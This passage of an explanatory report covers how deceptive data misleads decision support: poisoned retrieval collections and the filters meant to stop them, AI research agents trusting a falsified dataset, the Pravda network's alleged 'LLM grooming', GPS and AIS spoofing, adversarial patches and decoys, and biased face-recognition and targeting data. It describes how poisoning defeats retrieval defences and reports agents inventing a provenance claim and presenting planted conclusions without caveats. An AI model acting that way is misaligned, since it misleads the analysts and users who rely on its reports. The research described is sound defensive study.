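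The tests of the defence did not include genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning, which can find effective wording by trial and error without access to the search model's internals. Most of the tests also checked only whether the search retrieved the planted documents. In a separate test, Thornton gave the documents directly to five language models in 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of the scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. The harmful content in that test was advice on defeating security controls, which models learn to refuse, but they would have no such reason to refuse to repeat a false statement about a bridge.

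The type of collection also affects how easily planted text can be noticed. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, the search fetched all 25 planted pairs, but it also fetched them for most ordinary questions, where somebody might notice them. Text about bypassing passwords is more conspicuous in an encyclopedia than on a security forum. By the same logic, a forged logistics report would be hard to spot in a military archive with many real ones.

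Keyword search alone is too weak to replace vector search. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) tested both on a poisoned collection. Keyword search put the right document in the top five for 7% of questions, compared with 26% for vector search.

### Filters between the search and the answer

RAGuard checks the documents after the search has fetched them. The system answers the question with all five documents, then answers it five more times, leaving out a different document each time. It gives document $i$ a suspicion score:

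$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda \max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

The value $s_i$ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is removed. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the tests. The system discards the document with the highest score and answers again. Kumar and colleagues also trained the search model to rank poisoned passages lower, but this alone did not stop the attacks.

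No attack on vector search succeeded with the filter in any completed run, compared with 3–10% without a defence, depending on how much of the collection was poisoned. But the runs were small, with 33 to 190 questions open to attack in each condition. Zero successes in 33 questions is still compatible with a true rate of about 9%. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested the filter against PoisonedRAG, and they acknowledge that its design makes it fail when several planted documents agree, because removing any one of them leaves the false answer in place.

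The filter can also remove the best evidence. If four reports repeat an old estimate and one new source correctly contradicts them, the new source will strongly affect the answer and may look suspicious. Kumar and colleagues list this false alarm among the known failures. It would be a serious problem for an intelligence service, which often pays a great deal for the one source that differs from the rest.

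*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the fetched documents with each other and removes those that differ from the majority. The paper proves that this method works under certain conditions, one of which is that fewer than half of the fetched documents are planted. An attacker with enough websites can try to plant half or more.

### A corrupted dataset and the agents that used it

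AI agents also search for, download and analyse data themselves. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when one of the available datasets is a falsified copy of a real one. For one of their five topics, traffic stops in Philadelphia, the genuine data ended in mid-2018 and showed little change in the rate at which police stopped Black drivers. The researchers added invented records up to 2024, which showed a clear rise in one version and a clear fall in another, and wrote descriptions to match.

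In one study, researchers gave research tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without mentioning any dataset. Over 450 runs, the agents downloaded falsified data in 84% and presented the attacker's conclusion without a caveat in 49.56%. The latter rate was lowest for Codex, at 31.3%, and highest for Gemini, at 62.0%. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually mistook it for a methodological error. Data falsified to exaggerate a finding worked about as well as data falsified to reverse it.

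Asking the agents to be more critical reduced the damage, mainly because they downloaded the false dataset less often, but it did not clearly improve their ability to recognise the data as false. Having the genuine dataset as well did not always protect them, since some agents accepted the false description's criticisms of the genuine data and doubted that instead. One agent stated that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, which nobody had claimed.

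In a second round of 450 runs, a five-part check of each dataset's provenance eliminated false conclusions stated without caveats, although the agents still used the falsified data in 40% of the runs with the check. For ethical reasons, Gyevnár and colleagues kept the files in private storage that looked public to the agents, so moderators and other users could not notice the files as they might have on the open web.

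### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unconnected to the Russian newspaper Pravda, is the best-known suspected attempt to plant material for AI systems on the public web. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Centrum.cz's Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* puts their output at more than 3.6 million articles a year. It also cites an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR that counted over 800,000 articles on the German-language site in three years and traced 80% of the sources to Telegram channels.

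Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder reports that one of them has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably aimed at software. Its researchers named the tactic "LLM grooming", which covers getting text into both training data and search results. They set out their case in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave answers containing the network's content without mentioning its links to Russia.

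Audits have produced very different estimates of the effect. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported the first widely cited figure for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots by repeatedly asking them 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland and coding 416 answers by hand. In 2026 an audit by the British think tank Demos covered a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Euronews (2026) describes as a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, gives the result for 3,000 answers.

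| Audit | Material tested | Chatbots or models | Answers that backed the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, most about specific Pravda claims | 4 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, from Miller | 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice | 5 | 16.6% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to reject it. The last criticism is debatable, because the breakdown in The Decoder puts answers that identified the disinformation (48.2% of the total) in a separate group.

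The larger dispute is about the cause. In the April 2025 audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Fourteen of the 34 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from similarly narrow questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of questions. They instead blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search finds mostly poor sources.

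That argument is stronger against poisoned training as an explanation than against poisoned retrieval. An attacker who relies on search would expect to succeed where there are few competing sources, so deliberate planting could produce the same pattern. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason. The April 2025 researchers themselves accept that someone can create a void artificially.

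Evidence of intent is stronger for another Russian operation than for the Pravda network. Leaked plans that Bloomberg reported in 2026 describe 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month. The case for intent in the Pravda network still rests mainly on its huge output and tiny readership. Demos has faced a similar objection. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots repeated the claims about one time in six, but says this does not show that anyone built the websites to influence chatbots.

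Later results suggest that chatbots have become harder to fool with known stories. NDR's journalists asked 30 questions in 2026 and found the Pravda network among the cited sources in two cases. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tried 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and found that chatbots did surprisingly well, although it advised more caution about the AI summaries above some search results. All these tests used falsehoods that researchers had already identified, whereas a newly planted story has no published correction for the chatbot to find.

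### Open sources beside classified holdings

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that ordinary users will seldom see planted material, because it appears only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. But intelligence analysts ask such questions every day. For example, hardly any reliable websites report where a particular brigade gets its fuel, so a planted page on the subject would have little competition.

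Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision support systems generally work better with more data, so agencies still have good reasons to use open sources. It also mentions a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI system combined intercepted signals with open sources. However, adding web pages to a classified archive can make it easier for outsiders to alter, because they may only need to publish a page instead of deceiving a sensor or a human source, or breaking in.

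Ordinary ranking makes planted documents more dangerous because it ignores where a passage came from. Unless the designers add reliability to the score, a Telegram post and a report from a tested human source are ranked only by their similarity to the query. The language model may then combine the two in one fluent sentence, and the reader cannot tell which half came from the internet. If 40 websites copy one false claim and a single classified report contradicts it, a filter that favours the majority claim will discard the classified report. The 40 copies may also look like independent confirmation, an old intelligence problem known as circular reporting.

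Secrecy gives some protection, because outsiders cannot see the questions or the collection. Thornton tested attacks on a collection of 156,777 documents from a network-security company. In all three scenarios, planted documents written for a different collection failed, while those tuned with the target system's own vector model ranked first or second. Three scenarios are very few, but the results suggest that an agency should keep its choice of search model secret. An attacker can still guess many of the questions, since during a war, for example, someone will ask which bridges can carry tanks.

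Secrecy also makes errors last longer. An agency that does not want to reveal its questions to a public search engine can copy web material into its closed network and search it there. If the website later corrects or deletes a false article, the copy stays the same until someone updates it. When an answer draws on both classified and public sources, the agency will normally classify the whole answer, so outside specialists who could have recognised a fake web page never see it.

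## False position signals and deceived sensors

Governments combine ship positions and other open-source data with their own intelligence. Companies collect the positions from ships' radio broadcasts and sell them. A radio transmitter can be enough to falsify this record, without access to a database or website, because the equipment that produces the positions does not check who sent the signals.

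### From the satellite to the tracking map

Each satellite in a navigation system such as GPS continuously transmits the time and its own position. A ship's receiver measures how long the signals take to arrive and turns each delay into a distance. For satellite $i$ at position $s_i$:

$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - r \rVert + c\,b$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance, $r$ is the ship's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

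The calculated position is correct only if the signals are genuine. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues point out in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) that civilian GPS signals usually have no encryption and no proof of origin. If a nearby transmitter sends stronger imitations of the real signals, the receiver uses their false delays and calculates a false position.

The navigation system passes the position to a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require one on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course every two seconds to three minutes, mainly to prevent collisions. Stations on land and satellites pick up the messages, and tracking companies plot the ships' positions on a map.

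A station that receives a message cannot tell from its contents whether the ship is really there, or whether it exists.

### Misled ships and misled observers

Satellite spoofing makes a ship's own screens show the crew a false position, which the ship's transponder then broadcasts to everyone else. In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported position had shifted onto a false straight line, and it was stuck for more than five weeks.

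A false position broadcast can mislead observers even when there is no ship or crew. In November 2026, tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker, the *Khat Shekan*, sailing past the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by gCaptain, reports that the ship had no International Maritime Organization registration number and no record of earlier voyages. Analysts think it may not exist.

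Real ships also send false positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the United States, the EU and Britain sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, appeared at several places on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the route reported normally. According to Raymaker and colleagues, a smuggler might prefer this to switching the transponder off because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. People in the port can see the ship, so the false track is meant for distant regulators and commodity traders. The study found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably doing this, depending on how strict the test was.

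News reports call both practices spoofing, but an agency has to respond to them differently. It should warn a ship that has lost its true position and investigate one that is hiding it. Tracking data gives some clues to the cause:

| Cause | Position on the ship's own screen | Usual trace in the tracking data |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite spoofing | False | Many ships in one area jump or drift alike |
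| Jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals | Missing | Reports from several ships stop or become irregular |
| False broadcast by a real ship | Correct | One ship has a false track |
| Two ships using one identity number | Correct on both | One "ship" jumps between two places |
| Faulty receiver | False | One ship has errors that its neighbours do not |

### What a jump can show

Suppose a ship reports a position and, 60 seconds later, another one 40 km away. The implied speed is:

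$$v = \frac{d}{\Delta t} = \frac{40\ \text{km}}{60\ \text{s}} = 2{,}400\ \text{km/h}$$

Large container ships are designed for 19 to 25 knots. If a ship's reported positions and times imply a speed of about 1,300 knots, either at least one of the positions or times is wrong, or the messages came from two ships. The calculation cannot show which. But if the reported positions of 30 ships with different owners jump to the same airport within a few minutes, 30 separate faults are very unlikely. Interference with the satellite signals would explain all the jumps.

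Most jumps in ships' reported positions have more ordinary causes than interference with satellite navigation. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, examined 966 million messages that 37,460 ships sent in Korean waters in November and December 2024. They first removed messages from ships that shared an identity number, and old messages that the network had resent with a new timestamp. The resent messages affected a third of all ships. About a million implausible movements remained, and 86% of them came from 76 ships with persistent faults. Only 424 belonged to the 48 events in which several ships showed implausible movements together.

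Some of the 48 cases may also have innocent causes. In the one case that Park and colleagues describe in detail, the reported positions of two ships repeatedly jumped by about 200 metres, while that of a third ship nearby did not. Raymaker and colleagues treat errors of a few hundred metres as normal, since signals reflected from the coast can cause them.

### The global measurement

Raymaker and colleagues looked for interference in worldwide AIS data from late November 2024 to early February 2025, covering more than 367,000 vessels. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its speed and direction and corrected the prediction with every new report. It flagged any report that put the ship on land or more than 5 km from the predicted position, or that implied a speed above 60 knots. An episode of interference began when the software flagged at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute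 window, and ended after two hours without a flagged report.

In the second stage, the researchers looked for ships whose episodes of bad position data overlapped. For each episode, the software drew a line from the last good position before it to the first good one after it. It marked a zone wherever at least five crossings between different ships' lines lay close together. The researchers set aside ships whose episodes did not overlap with another ship's.

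The first stage found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, or about 0.7% of the total. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, and 71% lasted less than an hour, but 68 episodes lasted more than a day. These durations measure how long a ship was affected, not how long a transmitter was on. The software discarded episodes shorter than 30 minutes, so the true median may be lower. In parts of the Black Sea, the North Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, interference continued for at least a week at a time.

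The second stage produced 31 zones, which the researchers graded by strength of evidence:

| Evidence of spoofing | Zones | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive pattern, supported by outside reports | 13 | East Asian seas (6), Black Sea (4), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Distinctive pattern only | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
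| Weaker pattern | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

The pattern of false positions affects how easily a crew notices the problem. Off Gaza, ships appeared to be at Queen Alia airport in Jordan, which any crew would recognise as false. Bursts of these jumps coincided with escalations in the fighting, so the ships were probably not the target. In the Red Sea, ships shifted onto a straight line at sea, which is much easier to mistake for a real course. The bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other ships showed this pattern in January 2025, months before the *MSC Antonia* ran aground. The latitude of the false line was the same to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre, so the same source was probably responsible.

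Raymaker and colleagues propose warning crews with maps of interference, similar to weather charts, and the Red Sea case supports the idea. They also note that the software found the Hormuz zone more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran. This is weak evidence that interference predicts wars, because many of the other zones were in peaceful waters.

Nobody can calculate the study's error rate because there is no independent record of all the ships' actual positions. The software misses position shifts of less than 5 km and interference that affects only one ship, so the total is too low. False alarms seem rare, at least in crowded waters. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand.

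### A two-stage detector and its false alarms

*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems et al., 2026) describes a public tool that uses the same basic idea with simpler rules. It has collected AIS data from land stations since mid-December 2025. The first stage looks for two consecutive positions that are too far apart and imply too high a speed. It discards records with a coordinate of zero, an invalid time or a placeholder identity number, which often belongs to an entry such as "NATO SHIP". In the second stage, at least two ships must jump from the same area, typically within 10 km of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres.

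By February 2026, the tool had found repeated events near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and Murmansk, in the Black Sea and in the harbour of Haifa. It also found a rare case in Moscow, apparently involving boats on the river. Winkel and colleagues cite earlier measurements near Kaliningrad, so at least some of the Baltic interference that the global study lists as newly identified was already known.

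The clearest false alarms come from Amsterdam. Nearly every day, ships there seem to jump to distant places, some in Africa, and these jumps pass both stages. One cause appears to be an error that puts a ship back in the port it has just left. The second stage removes the error when it affects one ship, but not when it affects two ships from the same port, because they have then jumped from one area to one point, which meets the rule for spoofing. Winkel and colleagues therefore want a person to review the results, and they do not treat an event that passes both stages as proof of spoofing or of who caused it.

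The two studies disagree about jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west. Winkel and colleagues' tool discards them because a transmission error in a single coordinate can produce them. Raymaker and colleagues count them as strong evidence in the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 ships made such jumps at the same time on 31 December 2024. A public US data feed showed the same event, which makes a fault in one company's data less likely. But only 13 ships met the strict test for an episode, so the Gulf is one of the weaker cases among the 22 zones in the top two grades.

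### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war with Iran made GPS interference in the Gulf far more common. The shipping intelligence company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships on 28 February, the first day of the war, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only 655 between the start of the war and 3 March, with interference typically lasting three to four hours. The companies evidently count differently, so a decision support system that uses one company's figures also relies on its definition of an affected ship. An expert later told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected an average of 970 ships a day in June, according to UA.News' *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming*.

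The interference also affects people far from the Gulf. In March, tracking maps showed ships sailing in straight lines towards the strait when they were anchored or heading elsewhere. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, notes that energy analysts rely on these tracks to follow oil shipments. A naval analyst counting ships entering the strait would have faced the same false tracks.

Iran is not necessarily the only source of the interference. In The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, analysts at the tracking company Starboard say that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also be interfering with the signals, since this can throw satellite-guided weapons off course. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that maritime authorities have advised crews to rely more on radar and eyesight, and that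 shipping companies are retraining them in traditional navigation.

### Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns

Radar and eyesight help because they observe the ship itself rather than relying on what it reports. An adversary can deceive them too by changing what they observe. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses the term "evasion" for attacks on a model's input, as distinct from poisoning. Unlike a backdoor, evasion requires no earlier access to the model or its training data.

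A decoy has the colours and shape of a tank, so the model reports a target that is not there. Camouflage hides or changes these features on a real tank, so the model misses it. Neither method requires knowledge of AI, and both can also deceive people.

A printed pattern, which researchers call an adversarial patch, is designed specifically for a model. In the notation used earlier for poisoning, the attacker looks for the pattern $p$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

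$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} L\big(f_\theta(x \oplus p),\, y\big)$$

Here $x \oplus p$ is the picture with the pattern in it, and the parameters $\theta$ stay the same. To a person, the pattern looks like a colourful poster lying on a vehicle, but it can stop the model from recognising the vehicle.

### RAND's feasibility tests

Research papers on adversarial attacks against AI often report very high success rates. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide something from the US military. They concluded that many of the attacks were impractical and that ordinary deception was often cheaper and more effective.

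In the main test, a drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers had full knowledge of the three models they attacked. When they added the patterns digitally to the images, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patterns on the real Jeep could still cause errors at about 100 feet, where the software detected two objects instead of one. Above that height the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that hiding an object from high-flying aircraft would require patterns at least the size of football fields, which are too large for moving vehicles.

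Hiding a vehicle is even harder on video. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the model would identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This estimate may be too optimistic for the defender because consecutive frames look almost the same. A pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, so the failures may come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

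In a separate digital test on a simple image classifier, keeping the model secret gave little protection. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The main obstacle for attackers was getting the pattern to work outdoors.

Two further experiments compared other sensors and simpler tricks:

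- In simulated radar images, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57% to 32%. After retraining, the score was 56%. The reflectors also appear as bright spots, which draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide.
- A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, added static to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, to 32%. The comparison is unfair to the sophisticated attack, however, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software.

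*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real conditions. It adds that, if the attacker can get access, breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical than attacking the model mathematically.

RAND's study covered only attempts to hide objects and left decoys to future work. Its argument about distance applies best to distant aircraft and satellites. A small attack drone flies down to its target, so it may come close enough for a pattern to matter, although by then an operator may already have chosen the target.

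### Paint and dummies in Ukraine

During the war in Ukraine, pictures appeared in June 2026 of Russian supply trucks painted in black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL (*Zebra Trucks*) that such paint makes a truck look unlike the pictures in the training data. The Ukrainians would then have to retrain the model on thousands of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with a different, swirling design has already appeared.

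Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out that the paint also makes the truck more conspicuous to a human pilot and does nothing against a thermal camera. Whether it works is unknown. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, would say only that its side keeps adapting. The original version, used on ships in the First World War, also gave unclear results. Britain's Admiralty found in 1918 that enemies attacked painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and unpainted ones on 1.12%, but that a smaller share of the painted ships sank when hit (43% against 54%).

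Russian troops have also set up mannequins in uniform beside pickup trucks with mock machine guns. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says they are probably meant for drones with machine vision, and that no reliable data exists on their effect. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. The Ukrainian side uses old methods too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing the Russians were listening.

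These cases fit RAND's expectation that soldiers would choose ordinary deception, since none involves a pattern calculated to defeat a particular model. They show only what armies try. Nobody has published how often a drone missed a striped truck or attacked a mannequin.

They also suggest that decoys are the largest gap in RAND's study. Zhang and colleagues note that many false detections could overwhelm the analysts who check them and eventually force commanders to ignore the system. A dummy launcher can therefore help the enemy even if every analyst who sees it recognises it as a dummy.

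## Biased data about people

Data about people can mislead even when every record is correct and nobody intends to deceive. The people in a model's training data may differ from those it later assesses. The labels may stand in for something nobody can observe, such as loyalty to an armed group. An agency's past decisions also determine where it looks next, and therefore which new records it collects. Each of these faults can harm innocent people. Each can also weaken security, because an agency that investigates the wrong people has less time to investigate the right ones.

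### How a face search goes wrong

The best measurements of unrepresentative samples come from face recognition. The software turns a photo of an unknown person into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known people in a database called the gallery. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists everyone who scores above a threshold.

If the person is in the gallery but not on the list, the search has missed them. If the person is not in the gallery and the software lists someone else, the result is a false positive. A higher threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses.

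The false positive rate also depends on who is in the gallery. For a search with a photo of someone from group $g$, it is roughly:

$$F_g \approx n_g\, m_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people from that group in the gallery, and $m_g$ is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different members of the group that score above the threshold. The formula ignores matches between groups, works only for small rates, and does not describe how some algorithms search.

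NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A thousand searches for each sex would therefore produce about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, such differences can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data. A model trained on few faces from one group may give high similarity scores to different people in that group. Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition* that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Better cameras do not solve the problem, because the differences also appear with high-quality portraits. Missed matches depend much more on photography,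 such as whether the camera underexposes dark skin.

### The test of the British police system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search custody photos in the Police National Database. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers from each of three ethnic groups and both sexes. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

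Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied thresholds:

| Group | Found at threshold 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.9% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
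| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 ended the inequality in false positives, because no group had any, but the software then missed 13% of Black people and only 2% of Asian people.

The differences at 0.8 are too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratios are uncertain. The figure for White people has a standard error as large as the figure itself, so it probably comes from a single volunteer. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

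A false positive mainly affects the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. Which people are wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to match arrest figures, the shares were 9% and 29%. It concluded that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But the bias is still visible, because Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests and White men for 69%.

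The test photos were clear, but police often search with poor images from security cameras. Grother shows that very low resolution can itself cause false positives. The laboratory also tested the software without the officers who normally review its candidate matches.

The political dispute was about who had known of the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. But a longer list of suspects is not evidence of a better search, because at a match threshold of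 0.7 the software named at least one candidate in a third of the searches that should have returned nobody.

The bias is not inevitable. The police were using software from 2020, which its maker has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A different algorithm, intended for a new national service, found everyone and produced no false positives in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

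### NIST's comparison of algorithms

NIST tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found more false matches among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, with large variations between algorithms. Some developers have since reduced the differences, but according to NIST's December 2025 summary, leading algorithms still generally make more errors for some groups than for others.

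NIST's current search test uses a gallery of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women produce a false positive. In its examples, the rate is about 19 times as high for West African women and about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or roughly 40% of searches. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times the East European rate.

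Part of the gap comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. Adjusting for these numbers with the formula above reduces the factor of 200 to about 60 and raises the factor of 19 to about 50. An agency with a different gallery would therefore see different false positive rates, even with the same software and threshold.

Age also affects error rates. Grother reports results for a 2023 algorithm at a threshold meant to produce one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Old photos cause missed matches. When the gallery photo showed someone in their early teens and the new photo was taken ten years later, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and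 22.3% of men.

The consequences can be serious even when people review the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

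### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

Whether someone is an "operative" of an armed group depends on how the term is defined, unlike whether two photos show the same person, which is a question of fact. A developer who wants a model to find operatives must therefore first decide which people in the training data count as examples.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a person takes part in fighting ($y$), but its training data records only whether people have ties to an organisation ($z$). The model then learns to estimate $P(z \mid x)$ from a person's data $x$, not $P(y \mid x)$. More data can improve the estimate of $z$, but having ties to an organisation is still different from fighting.

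Israel's Lavender system is the best-known reported example. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It compared people with known operatives, using signs such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

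According to a source who worked with the data science team, the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when they trained the system. The training data included data on civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Their communication patterns resemble those of other civilians, so including them made the system more likely to mark civilians. Other sources said the army widened and narrowed its definition over time, which changed the number of targets.

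The reported error rate of about 10% comes from a manual check of several hundred people whom the system had marked. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. But the check measured affiliation with Hamas, not participation in fighting. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the developers, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correctly identified. The share of marked people who were not fighters could therefore have been higher than 10%.

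Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Even if officers had no tendency to trust the machine, this check could not have revealed a wrong label, because a male civil defence worker would pass it.

The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to designate people as targets. It described its systems as auxiliary tools and said an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. No outside researcher has published a test of Lavender, so the error rate and the account of its training come from the officers' testimony. A database of operatives also needs a definition of an operative, so the army's description does not settle how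 people are labelled.

### Two districts with equal crime

Past decisions can bias new data even if the labels are accurate. Suppose 100 crimes a month occur in each of two districts, A and B. Police have recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. They now divide patrols in proportion to these counts and record only the crimes that patrols see.

With 60% of the patrols, A produces 60 new records the next month, and B produces 40. The totals are now 120 and 80, so A still has 60%. In general, if A has a share $s$ of $R$ existing records and each district has $c$ crimes a month, the expected share after another month is:

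$$s' = \frac{sR + sc}{R + c} = s$$

The expected imbalance never corrects itself, however long the police collect data. The new records also appear to confirm the forecast, because when a program predicts 60% for A, 60% of the new records will come from A.

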